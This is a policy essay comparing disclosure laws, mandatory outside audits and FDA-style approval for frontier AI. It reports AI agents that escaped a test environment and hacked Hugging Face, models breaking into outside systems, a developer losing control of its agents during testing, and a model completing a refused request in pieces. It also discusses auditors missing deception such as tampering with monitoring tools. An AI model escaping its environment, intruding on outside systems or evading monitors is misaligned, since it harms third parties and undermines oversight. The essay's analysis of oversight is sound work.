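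The EU and California systems catch different problems. An official in Brussels can see and ask about evidence that a company would never publish, but if that official lacks expertise or time, nobody else may notice a mistake. In California, any researcher can criticize what a company publishes, but they see only the summaries and whatever else the company chooses to add. The two approaches would work better together, and the EU code doesn't stop companies from publishing more.

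The EU also has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web. Enforcement starts a year later for models that were already on the market when the duties began (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). SB 53 gives California no comparable power to test a model or stop its release.

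### Can a company comply by promising little?

The main objection to SB 53 is that a developer can satisfy it with vague or weak rules. The law requires thresholds for catastrophic risk, for example, but the developer sets them. A company could promise to run "appropriate" tests and apply "proportionate" safeguards, and outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken that promise. Stelling and colleagues gave low scores to companies' voluntary frameworks, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard that would force companies to improve them.

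Supporters reply that a company that breaks a promise in its SB 53 framework now violates state law, in addition to risking its reputation. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous, only that the company broke its promise. Specific promises also help outsiders spot a breach. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing.

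This is a good reply when a company has already made a clear promise. But it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to advise against clear promises, because each one creates a possible violation. A developer that writes "we will run this test every three months" takes on more legal risk than one that writes "we test regularly", even if the first developer is more careful. One way to measure this effect would be to compare how companies worded their frameworks before and after January 2026.

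Companies can also withdraw promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Under SB 53, a developer can drop even a central commitment from its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require a good justification. The publication requirement is useful because it prevents a company from changing its framework quietly, but a company under pressure from competitors could still change it.

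The most direct remedy is for someone other than the developer to set minimum standards. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI developers. The recommendations, which are not yet law, would keep publication but no longer let companies decide what counts as safe enough.

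The "verify" half of the Carnegie argument has a similar weakness. SB 53 gives officials summaries and incident reports, but no right to inspect a company's evidence or repeat its tests. A company must disclose in its transparency report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can lawfully report that none were. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual compliance audits from 2028.

### Has disclosure informed later rules?

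California moved toward stricter rules within a year, consistent with the Carnegie argument, but the evidence that prompted this came largely from outside SB 53. State officials said that the July attack on Hugging Face, by OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment, fell below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside systems. In September, with these incidents in the news, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft the recommendations.

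OpenAI itself then asked California to broaden SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment is sensible. A law built around public releases can miss a lot when the danger arises during development.

It is too early to call the theory a failure. The confidential summaries may have influenced officials in ways the public can't see, and California's first annual report on critical safety incidents, with companies' identities removed, is not due until January 2027. But the first big change in policy followed incidents that companies disclosed without SB 53 forcing them to. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both kept quiet, the law might not have revealed the attack.

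### Enforcement by December 2026

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. California's biggest case against a frontier developer relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance.

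Some of the allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* closely resemble conduct that SB 53 prohibits. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is accurate, even an investigator with legal powers had trouble getting the full record.

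In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that California's suit singled the company out over a problem that every major lab has found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and would keep working with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

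SB 53 provides for civil penalties, but in this suit the older laws also let Bonta ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. The penalties he seeks are much smaller per violation than SB 53's. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that they are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, though the total would depend on how many violations the state can prove.

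New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, and the state is preparing to enforce it. On November 17, its Attorney General announced a new unit to lead enforcement of the state's AI laws. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes the unit as apparently the first state enforcement team to focus solely on AI.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. The companies may have a defense, because some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority, according to an October report in The Next Web.

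## The case for mandatory outside audits

Disclosure laws let outsiders check only what a developer publishes, so a researcher who suspects the developer of omitting a bad score may be unable to confirm it. Supporters of mandatory audits want outside experts to examine the evidence in confidence and publish their conclusions. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require such an audit, and a bill in Congress would go further.

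Brundage and colleagues set out the argument in January 2026. They accept that developers have good reasons to keep some things secret, since a full account of how a model might help someone build a weapon, or of how its safeguards work, could help an attacker. Much of the remaining evidence means little to people without expert knowledge. The public therefore can't judge from disclosure alone whether a developer's claims are true, and someone has to check them on the public's behalf.

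Supporters of mandatory outside audits argue that even honest developers can fall short in safety testing. Release deadlines can push a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off too early, and a company's staff may share assumptions that nobody inside thinks to question. An auditor who works with several developers can compare them and pass on good practice.

The case for making audits compulsory is that a careful developer that volunteers for one spends money and staff time that a careless rival saves. Brundage and colleagues want wide participation partly for this reason, though the next steps they recommend rely more on government purchasing rules and insurance than on a direct legal duty. Purchasing rules affect only companies that want government contracts. Several of the paper's authors worked at organizations that test AI models or insure AI risks and could gain work from the plan,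 so the paper's forecasts deserve some caution.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

An accurate audit of a model can still mislead people about the company that built it. The auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier model, with wider permissions, runs inside the company. For example, the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face in July was unreleased. A company may also change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the system in use.

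Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A model that refuses a request in a chat window may carry it out in pieces when other software chains many steps together. A developer may also guard its public service well but store its model weights carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Auditors can use computing records to find large undisclosed training runs, and they can interview staff to learn whether they follow the written release procedure.

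### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how thorough an audit was. The costs below are their rough estimates.

AAL-1 offers limited assurance about one AI system. The audit takes a few weeks to a few months and costs about $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors send requests to several versions of the model, read its chain of thought and switch some filters on and off. They also see a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff. They can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. But they take the company's word for most other things. They would miss an ability that takes great skill to draw out, a model the company hadn't mentioned, or deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion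 would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

An AAL-2 audit offers moderate assurance, takes at least several months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors get partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, unredacted safety cases and records of how the company made its decisions. They interview staff in several departments, rerun a sample of the company's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This is the first level at which auditors can detect selective reporting, because they can compare the published results with the underlying record. They still assume the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

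An audit at AAL-3, or high assurance, lasts several years. Auditors have full access to every model and may examine any system, process or decision. They follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and someone other than the company pays them. They should catch most concealment, including large secret training runs, but could still miss very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools.

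AAL-4, or very high assurance, is for people who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, check tamper-evident logs and take apart samples of hardware. The paper compares this to verifying an arms control treaty and suggests that an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need this level of assurance. Each of the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

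Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest, with heavy investment. Their claims about what each level can detect are untested expectations. A research group could test them by planting known faults in a mock developer's records and counting how many the auditors find at each level.

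### Compliance and adequacy

The levels describe how thoroughly an auditor investigates, but the purpose of the audit matters just as much. A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework or the law. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough to control the risk.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run one biology test before each release. The test has 200 multiple-choice questions, and the developer will add safeguards if the model gets more than 95% of them right. The developer runs the test on time, and the model scores 91%. The developer publishes the score and releases the model without extra safeguards. A compliance auditor checks the date, the score and the records, finds them in order and reports that the developer complied.

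An adequacy assessor reviewing the same release would ask whether this test could have revealed the danger. The questions test recall, but the main worry is that the model could guide an amateur through weeks of laboratory work. The developer also tested a version that refused some of the questions, which lowered the score, and nobody at the company can explain why it chose 95%. The assessor reports that the framework is inadequate. Both reviewers did their jobs correctly, but a reader who saw only the compliance report would be misled about the model.

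Anthropic broke its own policy in 2024 by finishing a round of tests three days late, but the delay probably made little difference to safety.

Compliance audits are easier to start with, because the developer has already written down the standard. They would catch a company that quietly skipped a promised test, but they let the developer choose the standard. Adequacy assessments address this by giving outside reviewers a lot of influence over questions on which experts disagree, such as how much help with biology a model should give.

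### What the laws and bills require

By December 2026, only Illinois had a law requiring frontier developers to hire an auditor. California had passed two laws about auditors, but neither required developers to use one.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois: SB 315 | Law | Requires yearly compliance audits from January 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
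| FRONTIER Act, for large developers | Proposal: House bill of July 2026 | Would require yearly compliance audits |
| FRONTIER Act, for very large developers | Proposal: same bill | Would add adequacy assessments by licensed bodies at least every six months |
| California: SB 813 | Law | Tells the state to set criteria for independent verification organizations by January 2028; use is voluntary |
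| California: AB 1405 | Law | Creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered ones from certain audits |
| Virginia: HB 797 | Law | Orders a study of licensing AI auditors |

#### Illinois

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the Illinois act and assess its internal controls. If the developer has fallen short, the report must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A developer that fails to arrange the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

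A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates final passage entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of whatever the developer has published. It doesn't mention access to staff or models, so a developer might argue that the auditor can read its test results but not rerun its tests.

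However, the audit in that text covers both the framework and the section's other duties, which include a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found that a system card had hidden an alarming result would have grounds to report it.

The auditor must also describe its methods and the kinds of information behind its findings, which would help readers estimate which assurance level the audit reached. But the developer redacts the report before sending it to the state, and the text gives Illinois officials no right to an unredacted copy, so they might not learn everything the auditor knows.

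#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, combines compliance audits with adequacy assessments. The audits would apply to frontier developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The assessments would apply above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because the bill counts spending, it could cover a heavily funded company with modest sales that the Illinois law would not.

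The bill would also partly fix the problem of compliance audits that hold developers to weak frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers could no longer set their own standards entirely by themselves. Auditors would have a right of access to personnel and systems as well as documents.

For adequacy assessments, the Under Secretary would license independent verification organizations, which the bill calls IVOs. The very large developer would hire one, and the process would then run as follows:

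1. The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time. It lists any weaknesses and recommends corrections.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or will do about them.
3. The IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

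The government could review a redaction that looked too broad and order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have to report it within seven days. The assessments would cover models a developer uses only in-house, which matters for automated AI research.

The bill doesn't penalize a developer for a bad assessment. The developer could keep selling its model unless the government used separate emergency powers. Bad publicity and official attention would supply most of the pressure to make changes.

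A bigger weakness is the standard that IVOs would apply under the U.S. House of Representatives bill. Safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a model with enormous expected medical benefits could pass despite a sizable chance of disaster. The IVO would also have to forecast those benefits, although its expertise would be in safety and the most detailed forecasts would probably come from the developer.

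#### California and Virginia

Governor Newsom signed California's two laws on September 9, 2026. The first, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to decide what an auditor needs to qualify as an independent verification organization, in consultation with working groups that include AI engineers and safety experts. It states that no developer has to hire such an organization or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, also describes the framework as voluntary.

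SB 813 gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, the court may consider that the developer had an audit under a recognized standard, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

California's AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors will have to register, follow independence rules and give each client a signed report. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Illinois's audit duty starts a year before California has to open its register, so the first Illinois auditors may not be on any state register.

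Virginia is at an earlier stage. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators there to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The Coalition is a campaign group that contributed to the Illinois and California measures.

### What outside reviews have found so far

These laws are all too new to have produced an audit, so the best evidence comes from reviews that developers agreed to. Brundage and colleagues judged that, as of December 2025, auditing in their full sense of the term did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They focused on what models could do and rarely examined safeguards or company decision-making. Developers often updated their systems without giving evaluators a chance to re-examine them.

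Government testers supply some of the clearest evidence that outside testing helps. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's systems in 2025. Competitors have the right expertise, but they may have reasons to be harsh, or to be lenient with a company that will soon test their models.

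Also in 2025, OpenAI changed its gpt-oss experiment on the advice of outside reviewers, which is direct evidence that a review can improve a test's design. But the reviewers didn't repeat the experiment, so they had to trust that OpenAI ran it as described.

METR's work at Anthropic covers a wider range of access. Brundage and colleagues count its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, though three of them were at METR. When METR reviewed the February 2026 risk report, it could use other evidence to accept a conclusion that the report had not justified. A reviewer with less access might have had to choose between trusting a weak argument and rejecting a correct conclusion.

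METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic's research pace went deeper, with access to internal data and staff that resembled AAL-2, but it examined one question rather than the whole company. After Anthropic's redactions, the public had to rely largely on METR's judgment. Confidential audits usually require the same trust in the auditor, but here the developer controlled both the access and the redactions.

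METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own material when it examined Mythos 5.1 before release, so the outside check closest to the release decision was one of the less thorough ones.

It is harder to tell what Anthropic changed because of these reviews. The company declared that its threshold for automated research had been met after METR had judged a crossing plausible, but METR's influence on that decision is unclear.

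These developers were also unusually willing to give reviewers access. A company that resented a compulsory audit could answer questions slowly or interpret "reasonably necessary" as narrowly as possible. The wording of an access clause will matter more for such a company than it has for Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Objections to mandatory audits

#### There may not be enough good auditors

A serious audit needs people who understand machine learning, biology, computer security and corporate governance. AI companies want to hire many of the same people. Brundage and colleagues say one of the main challenges is increasing the number of auditors quickly without lowering quality. They propose letting audit firms subcontract specialist work and creating an accreditation program.

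Demand for audits should be manageable at first because the duties apply only to the few developers with very large models and budgets. A $1 million audit is also a small expense, even for the smallest company that the Illinois audit duty covers.

The U.S. House bill deals with the shortage by delaying adequacy assessments until one year after the government licenses the first IVO with room for a client. It would also require a yearly report to Congress on whether there are enough IVOs. Illinois has a fixed date, which creates a clearer incentive to train auditors but also makes it more likely that developers will hire weak ones in 2028.

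Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors overseen by a public body that sets standards and can withdraw accreditation. They prefer this to government inspectors because they doubt that most governments could recruit and keep enough experts, and they would rather not concentrate so much power over AI in one institution. The public body would also need experts, but fewer of them.

#### There are no agreed standards

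According to Citizen Portal's summary of a California legislative hearing, the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed a draft of AB 1405 as premature. Its witness argued that there are no objective standards for judging the quality of AI auditors, and that registering auditors without them would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust.

The Chamber has a point, because Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but few exist for frontier AI. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognized framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023.

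The lack of settled testing standards is a much weaker objection to compliance audits than to assessments of whether testing was adequate. An auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test without settling what the best test would be, but two competent reviewers judging adequacy might apply different standards and reach opposite conclusions. Waiting won't necessarily solve this problem, because auditors tend to learn which standards work by carrying out audits. It would be sensible to begin with compliance audits and publish their methods while standards for adequacy develop. The state laws are roughly following this order.

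#### Auditors could leak secrets

Deep access gives more people a chance to steal or mishandle valuable information. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft. An auditor with several clients might also carry ideas from one to another, even by accident.

Companies in other industries routinely let financial auditors and potential buyers examine confidential records, sometimes in "clean rooms" that keep the information from people who could exploit it. AI auditors could work at the developer's offices on monitored computers. Technical methods might eventually let them test a model without seeing its weights and without the company seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

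Security measures can also undermine an audit. The Illinois General Assembly text lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, which could prevent an auditor from documenting a finding or rechecking it later. The House bill handles this better for adequacy assessments by requiring that restrictions to protect business secrets be narrowly tailored and that the assessor disclose any material limit on access.

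#### A clean report could reassure people too much

Many people believe that a clean financial audit report rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could be misunderstood in the same way. A headline saying that a developer "passed its safety audit" would be misleading if the auditor had checked only whether the developer complied with a weak framework.

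Assurance levels could reduce the misunderstanding if reports state them prominently and people learn what they mean. Auditors could also say when a finding expires. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a yearly audit could be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, with automated monitoring to detect those changes.

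Auditors also need a reason to find problems. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. This would make it easier to attract organizations to a risky job, but victims could not sue an IVO that was merely careless. The IVO could still lose its license if it approved inadequate safeguards without reporting the weakness.

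## The case for approval before release, as with drugs

Even under the House bill, a developer could keep selling a model after a bad assessment. Supporters of approval before release want the government to have the power to refuse permission. Most of them point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States.

The idea once had industry support. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reprints testimony in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licenses. Microsoft also lobbied for licensing. AI Now, a research group critical of large technology companies, asks whether such a scheme would mostly protect the dominant companies.

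*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the resulting data to decide whether the company may take that step. Governments often require companies to provide test data without making approval depend on it. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, made AI developers report certain test results but gave no official the power to stop a release because of them.

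### How a drug reaches the market

Suppose a company has developed a pill for high blood pressure and tested it in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA those results, details of how it makes the pill, and a written plan, called a protocol, for the first human trial. The FDA has 30 days to object, and it can halt a trial later if volunteers face unreasonable risk. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also approve the trial. It checks that the risks are reasonable and that volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to.

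In Phase I of the trials, the company gives the pill to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to learn what doses they tolerate. In Phase II, it tests the pill on up to a few hundred patients, looking for early signs that it works and for common side effects. In Phase III, it compares the pill with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. The company normally discusses the Phase III design with the FDA beforehand, including how many patients it needs and which outcome will count as success. It must register most of these trials publicly.

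In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug. A data monitoring committee of outside experts sees the results for each group as they come in, and can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is harming patients. The company's team normally doesn't see how the groups compare until the trial ends, which makes it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the results.

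If the results are good, the company applies for approval. Its application contains the protocols, manufacturing records, data on each patient and the company's own analysis. FDA statisticians rerun the main calculations and try others, FDA doctors read individual cases, and inspectors may visit trial sites and factories. The agency aims to finish a standard review in about ten months and a priority review in about six.

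The FDA approves a drug for particular uses and doses, which appear on the label. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other conditions, but the company may not promote it for them. After approval, the company must pass on reports of side effects to the FDA, which can require further trials, order new warnings or withdraw the drug.

Drug companies run and pay for their own trials, and the FDA rarely tests a drug itself. They therefore have the same basic conflict of interest as AI developers. Unlike AI developers, though, they answer to a regulator that sets the minimum evidence, sees the raw data and can refuse approval.

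Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached its CB-2 threshold, relying on red teamers who mostly used an earlier copy of the model. If release had required approval, a regulator with the FDA's powers would have made that decision instead. It could have asked for the red teaming to be repeated on the final version, read the transcripts and withheld approval until it was satisfied, though it might well have reached the same conclusion as Anthropic.

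The table compares drug approval with California's SB 53, the main AI disclosure law in force, and with self-governance.

| | US drug approval | AI disclosure law (SB 53) | Self-governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The company must show that the drug is safe and works | The company may release the model once it has published the required documents; the state must prove any violation | The company decides whether the risk is acceptable |
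| Test design | The company designs trials that must meet the regulator's minimum standards | The company chooses its tests and describes its approach | The company chooses its tests |
| Access to data | The regulator gets data on each patient | The public gets summaries; the state also gets summaries of risks from internal use | Outsiders get what the company publishes or shows to invited assessors |
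| Missing results | The regulator can compare the application with protocols it already holds | Outsiders can notice a gap if the company's framework names the test | Outsiders usually can't tell |
| Power to block | The regulator can halt a trial or refuse approval | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation | Company leadership |
| Monitoring after release | Compulsory reports of side effects; the regulator can require new trials or withdraw the drug | Compulsory reports of critical safety incidents | Whatever the company has promised to do |

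### Why a veto might produce better evidence

AI Now Institute argues that drug approval is at least as valuable for giving companies a reason to find out how their products work as it is for keeping bad drugs off the market. Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar who advised the project, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until there was an agency that could make companies research them. AI models are similarly opaque, and their developers have little commercial reason to explain them.

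Fines are a weaker motive than the need for approval. AI Now observes that rich technology companies can budget for fines as a yearly cost. A company that cannot sell its product until the regulator approves it has to take the regulator's questions seriously.

Carpenter and Ezell describe two ways a regulator's veto changes a company's behavior. First, the company tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants more evidence than the company does. Second, the company has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because it expects to seek approval for other products. Even very profitable drug companies have this incentive, because they earn the most from their newest drugs. It could be even stronger for AI developers, which replace their best models every few months.

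The FDA's best-known success in blocking a drug began in 1960, when a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. At the time, applications took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept returning the application as incomplete because she found the safety evidence poor. Thalidomide was already on sale in many other countries, where it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962, Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

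AI Now wants regulators to require proof of benefit for AI products too. It argues that every model carries some risk, so nobody can judge whether the risk is worth taking without evidence of what the product achieves. Providing this evidence would be difficult for developers of general-purpose models, who may not know what most customers will use them for.

A regulator's power to block a release gives companies a motive to produce evidence of safety, but not a method for producing it. The FDA's standards grew alongside advances in medicine, including the phased trials that cancer researchers helped develop. If an AI regulator had to rely on today's tests, developers would become very good at passing them, and government approval would not make the scores better evidence of safety.

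### Where AI fits the model badly

Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval is the best policy even for drugs. They list the conditions that make it workable for drugs and name several ways frontier AI is a poor fit.

#### Defining the product

A drug regulator approves a molecule that stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, whereas an AI product changes constantly. A developer can alter what a model will do by changing its filters or instructions, giving it a new tool or letting it run for longer. Requiring approval for every change would force the regulator to review trivial updates every week, but requiring it only for new models would let a developer make an approved model much more dangerous without further review.

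Carpenter and Ezell point out, however, that drug law helped create the units it regulates, through categories such as "Investigational New Drug". AI law has started to do the same. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, and the House bill would require officials to write criteria for what counts as substantial. Those lines will sometimes be arbitrary, as many are in drug law.

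Several companies may also be involved, with one training a model, another adapting it, and a third building it into a product. AI Now concludes that FDA-style approval suits finished applications better than the base models underneath them, because a regulator can test whether a product does one job safely. It suggests that financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide for base models. Approving finished applications makes sense for a tool that reads X-rays. It helps less with the dangers that developers' safety frameworks cover, since a base model that can help design a pathogen brings that ability to every product built on it.

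#### Uncertainty about what could go wrong

Drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have standard measurements for liver damage and good statistics on how often it occurs. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with "Knightian uncertainty" about AI, where people cannot put reliable probabilities on the outcomes and may not be able to list them.

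If a company gives a drug to 3,000 patients and none of them suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in a thousand, provided the patients resemble future users. (The rule of thumb for this upper limit is three divided by the number of patients.) If testers make 3,000 attempts to get weapons advice from a model and all of them fail, the same calculation applies only to attempts like theirs. An attacker will keep looking for a method that works, rather than choosing one at random.

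Supporters can reply that uncertainty about harm is a reason for more caution. If nobody knows what a model might do, it seems odd to let the company that profits from it assume it is safe. But a regulator facing the same uncertainty has no good way to decide when it has enough evidence. It might approve everything that passes a few familiar tests, or block models indefinitely because no developer can prove that nothing unexpected will happen.

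#### Harm that spreads

A company can learn about a drug's dangers by giving it to a limited number of consenting volunteers, because a bad drug mainly injures the people who take it, but a model can injure people who never used it. In July, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Testers also cannot run a trial in which some users try to start a pandemic with a model's help and others try without it, so they measure substitutes, such as how well people do at harmless laboratory tasks.

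A similar problem arises in medicine with vaccines and other biological products, some of which carry a risk of infection. Carpenter and Ezell note that infectious disease specialists often know many of the warning signs. AI testers are building similar knowledge, but they have far fewer past cases to learn from.

A rule that covered only sales would not have applied to the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face. Drug law doesn't have this gap, since a company needs permission before it first gives a compound to people. A close equivalent for AI would require permission before a developer used a powerful model in-house or connected it to the internet during tests. That would intrude on research much more than a check before release.

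#### Where it fits well

In one respect, frontier AI suits approval better than many industries do. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that an approval system may depend partly on having few enough companies for a regulator to watch. Only a handful of developers can afford to train the most capable models, and they need enormous data centers that are hard to hide. But regulators would find it much harder to observe the testing itself. A drug trial involves hospitals, patients and an ethics committee, so many people outside the company know about it. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model overnight on its own computers and delete the result.

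### A drug the FDA approved

The FDA's record includes serious mistakes. In 1999, it approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which was expected to cause fewer stomach problems than older drugs. In a later Merck trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, those on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart, which would explain the difference without Vioxx doing any harm.

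The medical journal article that reported the trial in 2000 left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Its authors later said that the attacks happened after a cut-off date. Merck had reported them to the FDA, whose reviewers discussed them publicly in early 2001, so the agency's access to the data exposed a fault in the published record. But the FDA didn't then have the power to order a change to a drug's label, so it had to negotiate with Merck, and a warning about heart risks didn't appear until April 2002.

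Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke compared with a placebo. A team led by David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order new warnings and further trials.

Vioxx fits the AI Now Institute's observation that the FDA is strongest before a product reaches the market and much weaker afterward. The trials before approval were too small and too short to settle whether the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, and once millions of people were taking it, Merck had much more to lose from a warning.

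The lesson for AI depends on how a developer releases its model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, faster than any company could recall a drug. But if the developer publishes the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, nobody can recall the copies. It would make sense to demand much more evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it releases a model it can withdraw.

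### The cost of delay

The main objection to drug approval is that patients suffer, and some may die, while a drug that would have helped them is under review. Officials are also biased toward caution, because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug but seldom notices the people an earlier approval would have helped.

Critics expect worse from an AI regulator. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, opponents of licensing quoted by AI Now, call it a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Models also go out of date quickly. At the pace of Anthropic's last two releases, four more versions could appear during one ten-month review. Some delays might also reduce safety, because a model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them, and a new model may have better safeguards than the one it replaces.

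Supporters reply that an AI review need not take as long as a drug review. Most of the delay in medicine comes from human trials, which take years because diseases progress slowly. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, the experiments that come before the decision account for most of the cost of approval. AI developers finish most of their safety tests in weeks. A regulator could also give selected users early access to a model, as the FDA does with some experimental drugs for very sick patients.

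Competition from abroad is harder to answer. If the US government makes every American developer wait, none of them loses ground to the others, but they may all lose ground to Chinese companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said in the spring that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. If he was right, holding back an American model could delay the danger but not prevent it. A six-month delay would still help a hospital that has software to repair, but it would help much less against a risk with no quick fix, such as new biological weapons.

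The delays the US government imposed in 2026 lasted days or weeks. They are weak evidence about a lasting system, because officials improvised the procedure.

### The US experiment with review before release

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation, began considering checks on such models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of an executive order would have made the checks mandatory.

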